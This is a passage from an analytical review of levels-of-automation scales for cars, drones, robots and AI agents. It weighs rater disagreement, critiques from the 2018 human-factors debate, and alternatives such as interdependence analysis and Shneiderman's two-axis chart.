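At SAE level 1, the braking decision can be near either end of the ten-level list. Its rating hardly changes at higher SAE levels, although the driver goes from watching the road to being a passenger, because the ten-level list covers who makes the decision but not who must notice when the system fails.

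Automatic emergency braking is even harder to place. It can stop a car without asking the driver, so its decision is at level 7 or above on the ten-level list. Under J3016, a car with no other automation is at level 0, because emergency braking intervenes too briefly to count as driving automation.

SAE level 3 has no counterpart on the ten-level list because the computer on that list may ask permission to act but never asks the human to take over. The step from SAE level 4 to level 5 has no counterpart either, because it extends the conditions in which the system can drive without changing anyone's authority.

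The levels used for AI agents are hard to translate to the ten-level list because they describe a whole job. Suppose a level 4 agent takes 200 actions to write a report and needs approval for six. On that list, those six are at level 5 and the other 194 are at level 7 or above. Averaging them would hide the six actions that the user cared enough about to control. A level 2 agent is even harder to place on the list, because the user does some tasks alone while the agent does others.

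Similar names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several agent scales. At level 2 of one, the AI is a "consultant" that contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the "consultant" and the agent leads the work. A company that asked for a "consultant-level" agent could receive either arrangement.

The SAE levels, defined in J3016, cover only driving, so they leave out some of the work that heavy machinery does. An excavator might drive itself across a site while a person operates its arm, or the other way round. Even a fully automatic arm would not raise the machine's level. Warg and colleagues suggest widening the driving task to an "operational task" that can include the arm, but the machine may then need two ratings.

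### The case for few levels

Drivers have to learn the levels, remember them and recognise, often within seconds, which one applies. Several proposals for cars therefore have fewer levels than J3016 and define them by what the driver does. A driver can follow an instruction such as "keep your eyes on the road" without knowing any level numbers. Mobileye, which makes driving technology, for example, has four categories based on whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel, whether their eyes must be on the road, and whether there is a driver.

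Warg and colleagues also summarise Koopman's proposal, which has four categories: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. He would limit supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways, because he doubts that ordinary drivers can reliably catch errors in harder manoeuvres, such as turning at an intersection. Testing is a separate category because its safety drivers have special training. It would be pointless on a scale of technical ability, since the same car could fall inside or outside it, but it matters for deciding who may sit behind the wheel.

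SAE has simplified its six levels for the public by sorting them into two groups. Heavy Duty Trucking describes an SAE chart that uses blue and green to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that don't.

Rules are also easier to apply with few levels, since every boundary with legal consequences needs a definition, a test and someone to apply it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to classify the risks of AI agents, and requires stricter governance at higher levels. This works only if companies can tell the levels apart. The framework also assumes that risk rises with the level, which Feng and colleagues question with an example. If a level 5 agent can earn money alone and a level 4 agent can do so after one easy approval, the two pose similar risks.

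Two raters are more likely to disagree about a system's level when the scale has more levels. Suppose they place the system on a line from 0, fully manual, to 1, fully automatic, and their readings differ by δ. A scale that divides this line into k equal levels has k − 1 boundaries. If δ is small, the chance that a boundary falls between the two readings, putting them on different levels, is about (k − 1)δ. The table uses δ = 0.05.

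| Levels | Chance of different ratings | Size of each disagreement, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | The whole scale |
| 4 | 15% | One third |
| 6 | 25% | One fifth |
| 10 | 45% | One ninth |

More levels cause more disagreements but make each one smaller. These effects cancel out, since the chance of a disagreement multiplied by its size is 5% in every row. A designer comparing prototypes can tolerate frequent one-level differences on a ten-level scale, but a regulator with separate rules for each level can't, because 45% of systems would be open to dispute.

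But the number of levels matters much less if only one boundary has legal force. The chance of disagreement about that boundary is about 5% whether the scale has two levels or ten. A regulator could therefore safely use a long scale if the rules depended on only one or two of its boundaries.

### The case for many levels

Designers need a scale that distinguishes between the designs they have to choose from. O'Neill and colleagues' "no autonomy" category groups together a computer that offers no help, one that lists every option and one that recommends a single answer, even though these require different software and give the operator different work.

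A finer scale also lets people change a system gradually. If an operator distrusts a drone that acts alone, a designer with only "manual" and "automatic" can offer nothing in between. With the ten-level list, the drone could start by recommending detours, then carry out those the operator approves, and later announce each detour and take it unless the operator vetoes it in time. The operator could stop at whichever step felt safe.

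Safety assessments may also need a scale with more levels. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. An agent certified for level 3 would have to consult its user, so assessors could focus on whether it asks the right questions at the right time. At level 4 or 5, they could focus on its long-term planning. If a certificate recorded only "supervised", assessors would not know which of these to test most carefully.

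Extra levels bring these benefits only if they mark real differences. A level is easy to add on paper, but someone then has to build, explain and test it. Zyga, a US Marine Corps drone officer, wrote in the Marine Corps Gazette (2020) that no single authoritative standard for levels of autonomy existed, and that one standard would not suit every application.

### Whether drivers and raters can tell levels apart

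A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, suggests that a system's name influences drivers at least as much as its level does. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five SAE level 2 systems, giving only their product names. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with at most about a third for any of the others.

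The survey supports giving drivers plain instructions, but it doesn't show how many levels they could distinguish after some training, because it tested reactions to names. A better test would let drivers use systems at all six levels, ask them to sort the systems by what the driver must do, and count the groups they make.

Halvachi and colleagues came closer to this in a study where 324 online participants used a simulated smart home with different levels of automation. When the home did something that conflicted with a person's wishes, such as turning off a light they had just turned on, higher levels reduced trust more than lower ones. This difference in trust between high and low automation shows that people responded to the level, but not that they could name it or tell it from an adjacent one.

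The history of J3016 suggests that specialists also struggle to tell the levels apart. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main change in the 2021 revision, seven years after the standard first appeared, was clearer language about the difference between levels 3 and 4. Fernández Llorca, writing about the 2018 edition, found level 3 "rather confusing". The levels describe whichever feature is in use, so one car can be at level 2 on a highway and level 0 in a side street, but he reports that people commonly think they describe whole vehicles.

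Published ratings give a rough idea of how consistently experts apply the longer scales. Zyga puts a car's cruise control at level 6 of a ten-level list, where the human has a veto. But cruise control does not announce each change of speed and wait for an objection, so level 7 fits at least as well. He puts a drone camera that tracks a target automatically at level 10, "human-not-required". Damilano and colleagues put a related mode, in which the whole drone follows the camera's target, at level 7. A difference between the modes may explain part of this gap, since their drone reports its new routes to the ground. But the operator can presumably cancel either mode, so level 10 is a strange choice for the camera.

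Even a three-band scale can leave it unclear which band a system belongs in. In Gao and colleagues' table, a computer that suggests one option is at level 4 and has no autonomy. In their text, however, the machine begins to recommend actions at levels 5 and 6, which would put the same computer in the partial band. These cases come from a handful of publications, so they can't show how often raters disagree. To measure that, researchers would have to give several raters the same descriptions of systems and compare their answers on a short scale and a long one.

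Feng and colleagues suggest replacing some of this judgement with a test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen threshold, a user gives it increasing help, starting with only approvals and then adding advice, until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

The assigned level depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose an agent scores 70% alone, 85% with approvals and 92% with advice. A threshold of 65% puts it at level 5, one of 80% at level 4 and one of 90% at level 3. Two laboratories would have to agree on the threshold and the tasks to expect the same level.

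The test also measures something other than what the levels define. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, but a weak agent would need a lot of help to pass, even if its developers had designed it to work alone. The test would then put it at a low level because it performed poorly, although its users might have no way to control it except the off-switch.

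## Criticism of levels as a design tool, and the replies

Some critics think a ladder is a poor way to describe automation, however many levels it has and wherever its thresholds are set. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense (DoD) stop using levels of autonomy. The Board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its task force had reviewed many DoD-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" for designing systems.

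The armed services had turned the levels into development roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. Engineers therefore worked on the functions the next level required, without asking which combination of people and machines would do the job best. The Board thought this led to brittle systems, which work well in expected conditions and badly in others, so the services had to add staff to fill the gaps. One of its examples was surveillance drones. Planners had expected about 20 patrols, but commanders came to demand 85 around the clock, and a single patrol often needed 170 people. The extra demand probably explains much of the need for staff, so the example is weak evidence against levels.

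The services had also spent time and money arguing over definitions. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, the Board rejected levels because the published scales were inconsistent with one another. The Board also worried that levels encourage commanders to imagine machines beyond anyone's control. It insisted that people supervise every system to some degree.

In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three points of view:

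- **Who uses it.** A drone's operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions. The leak drone might fly itself while the manager of 40 such drones still plans their work by hand.
- **When they use it.** The best division of work may differ between preparation, the main part of the mission and the return.
- **What the design gives up.** The Board lists five trade-offs, including the best performance in expected conditions against the ability to cope with surprises.

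These are good questions, but the designer still has to answer them. The Board called its framework a "candidate", and the details needed work. Its list and its table appear to swap the meanings of two trade-offs, "impact" and "perspectives". Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented the framework to defence companies on the Department's behalf. But the framework did not replace levels, and in 2022 Penney and colleagues again used five levels to describe drones for Air Force pilots.

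### The 2018 debate

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the same dispute. David Kaber, who had tested the ten-level allocation table with Endsley, wrote the lead article. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some objections he discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question.

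Kaber wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he explained that each level would come with a description of people's performance, workload and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. He used the SAE levels for cars as his example.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning asked their colleagues to consider dropping levels instead. They doubted that anyone could collect the data Kaber's plan required. Six SAE levels, two kinds of conditions and three measures make 36 results for a single driving situation, and a new display could change any of them. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that the necessary data on human performance did not exist and "probably never will".

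Jamieson and Skraaning say Kaber wanted to keep levels because they are "handy" and because researchers have nothing better to give designers. They reply that a model with poor predictions is not handy, and that a theory can be wrong even if no one has a replacement. Both replies are correct but limited. A designer with a deadline still has to use something, and some of the objections to levels apply more to particular scales than to levels in general.

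### Whether levels neglect the person

Nearly every line of the condensed ten-level list describes what the computer does. The Defense Science Board thought such scales drew designers' attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, make the same complaint about the levels for cars, whose names, such as "partial driving automation", refer only to the machine.

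This criticism is fair of the short list and the names, but less so of the 1978 table, which had a column for the human's functions, and of PACT, which specifies what the pilot does at each level. Feng and colleagues named their levels for AI agents after the user's role. Designers can therefore fix this fault without giving up levels.

Even so, a list of someone's duties doesn't show that they can perform them. "The driver supervises at all times" fully describes a role that people perform badly when they have to keep it up for long periods. Kirlik, in a response that Kaber summarises, argued that designers should study how people adapt to a system and build the interface around those habits. Suppose the leak drone's operators learn that detours of less than a kilometre are nearly always safe, and start approving them without reading them. A designer couldn't predict this habit from any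 scale of levels, and would probably discover it only by watching operators at work.

### Whether the parts of a job are separable

Johnson and colleagues argue that levels wrongly imply that designers can reassign each part of a job without affecting the rest. They distinguish task work, such as finding options and choosing one, from teamwork, such as requesting, approving and reporting. Giving the computer more task work also changes the teamwork.

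Their example is a computer that finds options and then waits for the human to ask it to select one. If the designer removes the wait, the computer moves to a higher level, but the human no longer sees the options or has a chance to influence the choice. In the storm example, an operator who knew that a helicopter was working south of the pipeline could have ruled out the southern detour. Without the wait, the drone might fly south before the operator could mention the helicopter.

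According to Kaber's summary, Naikar objected that levels describe who does each task but not who else could do it. Two drones that leave the choice of detour to their operators are at the same level, even if only one has software that could choose if its operator were busy. Jamieson and Skraaning raise other questions from their work on nuclear plants, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic devices or with one program that coordinates them, and whether one crew member or all of them should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels, which usually assumes one person and one computer.

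Endsley defended levels as one part of a larger model that also covers the interface and how people and automation interact. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes the designer's choices as what to automate, how much and when. These choices form a grid of functions and levels, and the level of any task can change over time. Wickens similarly argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others.

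Endsley's grid addresses the Board's complaint that levels imply one setting for a whole mission. It addresses Johnson and colleagues' criticism less well, because a designer can fill in each cell without considering how it affects the others. For instance, a designer using the grid would get no warning against combining automatic allocation with manual route planning, which the ALOA test bed allowed.

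### Whether higher is better

The word "level" and the numbers suggest a ranking, but Johnson and colleagues doubt that the steps have a fixed order. Whoever finds the options can limit the choice, much as the leak drone's filter does, so choosing an option is not clearly a higher function than finding the options.

They also point out that a machine's autonomy depends on how people define its task. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, entrants had to drive themselves round a course. A vehicle that succeeded was fully autonomous at that task but could not fetch groceries from a shop. One that could follow a road but not cope with traffic would count as semi-autonomous, or as fully autonomous if the organisers had asked only for road following. An engineering team could therefore reach the highest level on a roadmap by narrowing the task.

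Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and interprets the ten levels as implying that full automation is the goal. The history of the levels doesn't support this interpretation, because Sheridan and Verplank wanted to leave at least the higher-level planning to people, and the National Research Council later used levels to recommend less automation for riskier decisions. The air traffic controllers in Save's example also preferred the tool with the lower level of automation.

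The military roadmaps show that many people treated the highest level of automation as the goal, although levels can be used without doing so. Numbering the levels makes this more tempting, because a company can advertise a move from level 2 to level 3 in a few words, while a safer version of level 2 takes much longer to explain.

### Whether levels help a designer

Some practitioners tried to design with levels and gave up. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at Schlumberger, spoke for a technical group. The group had discussed two ten-level scales over five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody said yes. He then confirmed that his group considered them unfit for designing drilling automation. One audience's response is limited evidence, but these engineers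 had given levels a fair trial, as had the airlines that abandoned their rigid definitions.

Johnson and colleagues explain that levels may disappoint designers because a level labels a design, but designers can't use it to predict how well the design will work. They have to build and try different versions and compare them. Even Cummings, who had used levels in 2007 to compare how many drones one person could control, argued in 2018, according to Kaber, that they were useful in design only for classifying systems.

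Sheridan replied that he had never meant the levels to do more. Canellas and Haga quote his 2018 comment that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", a point he had already made in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. This is a good defence of the 1978 table, but it is less convincing for the four-stage model of 2000, which Sheridan and his co-authors offered as a basis for deciding what to automate. Critics can reasonably judge that model by whether it helps designers make that decision.

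Sheridan didn't give up on levels either. In 2018 he wrote that the car levels were unsuited to their purpose, but he also tried to repair them that year. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, argue that the definition of SAE level 3, at which the car may ask the driver to take over, is incomplete. They conclude that the list lacks at least one level and propose two solutions.

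Kaber later suggested a compromise in which designers would start with levels to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then use methods such as that of Johnson and colleagues for detailed design and prototype tests. Once the system was in use, they would observe how people adapted to it.

This order makes sense because a team with no prototype can still discuss whether an operator should approve each detour or only have a veto. But early decisions are hard to reverse. A team that chooses its radio link and displays to suit a veto may learn from a later analysis that operators need to compare several routes, when the display has room for only one.

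### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues call their alternative coactive design. It starts from interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other during a task. Dependence is hard when one party cannot continue without the other, as when a computer must wait for approval. It is soft when help improves the work but isn't required, as when a drone warns "running late" before anyone asks.

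The analysis has three steps.

1. **List the parts of the task.** This includes parts that people do without noticing, such as checking that a plan still makes sense.
2. **Ask how each party can support the other.** For every part, the designer considers what the person and the machine can each do, and how either could help if the other did the work.
3. **Derive what the design must provide.** Each party needs to observe what matters about the other's work, predict what the other will do next, and direct it where necessary. These needs become requirements for the displays, messages and controls.

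In their contribution to the 2018 debate, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich used the example of a humanoid robot planning its footsteps. The table below simplifies their example and adds invented details. The robot has to cross a patch of rubble while its operator watches through its cameras from another building.

| Part of the task | What the robot can do | What the operator can do | What the design must provide |
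|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the ground | Measure height and slope, but not recognise loose bricks | Recognise loose bricks in the camera picture | The robot's map over the picture, and a way to mark unsafe ground |
| Place the footsteps | Calculate a full set of steps in seconds | Notice a badly placed step | A display of every planned step, and a way to move one |
| Check the plan | Calculate reach and balance | Judge whether the route leads to the right place | A warning if the operator moves a step out of reach |
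| Walk | Move its legs and keep its balance | Notice that a brick has shifted | A display of the next step, and a way to stop safely |

The last column contains design instructions that the levels lack. Displaying the planned steps makes the robot's work observable and its next movement predictable, and the controls for moving a step and stopping make the robot directable. The warning is needed because the operator depends on the robot to calculate its balance and cannot do so alone.

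If the operator must approve the plan before the robot walks, the robot is at level 5 on the ten-level list. A robot that displayed only "Path found. Proceed?" would also be at level 5. Its operator could reject a plan with one bad step but couldn't correct the step, and might not know which one was bad. The two designs have the same level even though only the first lets the operator and the robot combine what they know.

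The table also helps when abilities change. Suppose a software update lets the robot recognise most loose bricks. In the analysis, the operator's help changes from necessary to useful, so the designer would keep the control for marking unsafe ground in case the robot missed a brick. A designer following a roadmap of levels might instead see the update as a reason to remove the operator from that part of the task.

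The main drawback is the amount of work. If each of n parts has p parties who could perform it, and any of the others could support the performer, the designer has to consider

n × p × (p − 1)

combinations. The footstep example has 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. A mission with 30 parts and three parties has 30 × 3 × 2 = 180, and with five parties it has 600. Designers can dismiss many of these quickly, but they still need to know what each party can do.

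The method also keeps some of the ladder's simplifications. Someone must decide where one part of the task ends and the next begins, and the robot in the example may reassess the ground while it walks. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2011 article, where they analyse level 6 and keep its steps in sequence only for the sake of discussion.

### Separate axes for control and automation

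Shneiderman objects that a single ladder of levels makes people think they must give up control to gain automation. He proposes a simpler alternative, a chart with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, on which a system can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the user frames the picture, chooses when to take it and can touch the screen to change the focus.

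His designs for a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients show all four combinations.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents overdoses |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

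The machine at the lower right can't measure the patient's pain, which is a good reason to give the patient a trigger. Shneiderman usually prefers the upper right, but he makes exceptions for airbags, which must deploy too quickly for a person to decide, and for playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. He also warns against the extremes of both axes, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

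The chart's axes roughly separate autonomy from authority, so a drone that can fly a detour but waits for approval combines high automation with high human control. The chart shows this combination clearly, whereas "level 5" sounds like a compromise halfway up the scale.

However, a product can score high on both axes partly because the chart combines several decisions. In the best pump, the patient decides when to request a dose and the software decides how much to give. If the patient wants a dose that the software flags as dangerous, only one of them can prevail. For that single decision, the kind the 1978 scale described, giving the computer more authority still leaves the patient with less. The chart is therefore a better guide to whole products than to individual decisions.

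Designers may also disagree about where a product belongs on the chart. Shneiderman says researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a manufacturer can place its own product in the upper right and nobody can prove the placement wrong.

Shneiderman also rejects the idea that computers are teammates, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues. He thinks it obscures human responsibility. His warning about language is sensible, but interdependence analysis doesn't depend on the metaphor. The footstep table would lead to the same displays and controls even if its author called the robot a tool. Jamieson and Skraaning advise against replacing levels with any single idea, including teamwork or trust, which gives both sides a reason for caution.

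### Levels in car regulation

Canellas and Haga extend the dispute to law. They begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla blamed him for not paying attention. At the time of writing, they counted six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles, five of them in Teslas at SAE level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

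They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team where only the other person has the instructions. The driver has to take over without warning and finish the job if the other person fails, and takes all the blame if the result is bad.

Their legal argument depends on whether the accidents were foreseeable. A court may hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between such accidents and a precaution the designer did not take. Canellas and Haga argue that scientists did know, citing research going back to the 1950s that found people cannot monitor a machine well for long. They also cite a 2014 review in which Feigh and Pritchett describe how people lose knowledge and skill when they rarely interact with a system, and how hidden dependencies between tasks lead to poor coordination and uneven workload.

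This is a strong argument against giving drivers nothing to do but supervise, but a weaker one against levels. Manufacturers had commercial reasons to sell cars that drivers only supervise anyway, and J3016 classifies systems without requiring anyone to build them. A regulator who wanted to restrict level 2 would also need a name for it. Koopman's proposal to limit supervised automation to simple highway driving uses its own category for this.

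Canellas and Haga identify a more serious problem for regulators in a footnote. Under J3016, a feature's level depends on what its manufacturer intends, not on any required measurement. They also report that many US states then allowed cars up to level 2 without formal regulation, so manufacturers had a reason to call a system level 2 even if drivers used it as if it were level 3. Better levels wouldn't remove this incentive, but requiring tests of how drivers use the system, run independently of the manufacturer, could.

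### What the alternatives give up

A law can refer to "level 3 or above", and a pilot can learn six levels in an afternoon, but an interdependence table with 180 entries is too long to put in a statute or remember during an emergency. Even critics of the present levels tend to want labels for the public. Mehler, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, propose two for car owners, "driving" and "riding", which amount to a two-level scale.

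Team design patterns may offer something between a single level and a long table. Van Tuijn describes them as simple diagrams of the roles and responsibilities in a team of people and machines. A crew could learn a few diagrams more easily than a long table, and the diagrams can show changes of role that a single level leaves out. Trainers and regulators would still need names to refer to them.

The alternatives also make comparison harder. A buyer choosing among 12 drones can rank them by level, however crudely. Interdependence tables would give the buyer much more information about each drone but wouldn't provide a ranking.

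Evidence that the alternatives produce better designs is also scarce. The Defense Science Board, Johnson and colleagues in 2011, and Shneiderman all support their proposals with arguments and examples. None reports an experiment comparing designers who used levels with designers who used the new method. Kaber noted in 2019 that some of the methods in the debate were still under development. Jamieson and Skraaning want to reject levels because predictions based on levels fail in realistic work, and by that standard designers should not yet rely on the replacements either.

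A direct test would be expensive. Suppose the new method improved designs by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with separate groups, researchers would need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.8)² ≈ 25

design teams in each group, and all 50 teams would have to build something that operators could try.

Researchers could start with a simpler version, giving 50 designers the description of a system with a known flaw, such as the Global Hawk planning software that displayed its status in hexadecimal code. Half would analyse it with levels and half with an interdependence table, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the flaw. This would take each designer a few hours, but it would measure only whether a method helps people find flaws in a written description.
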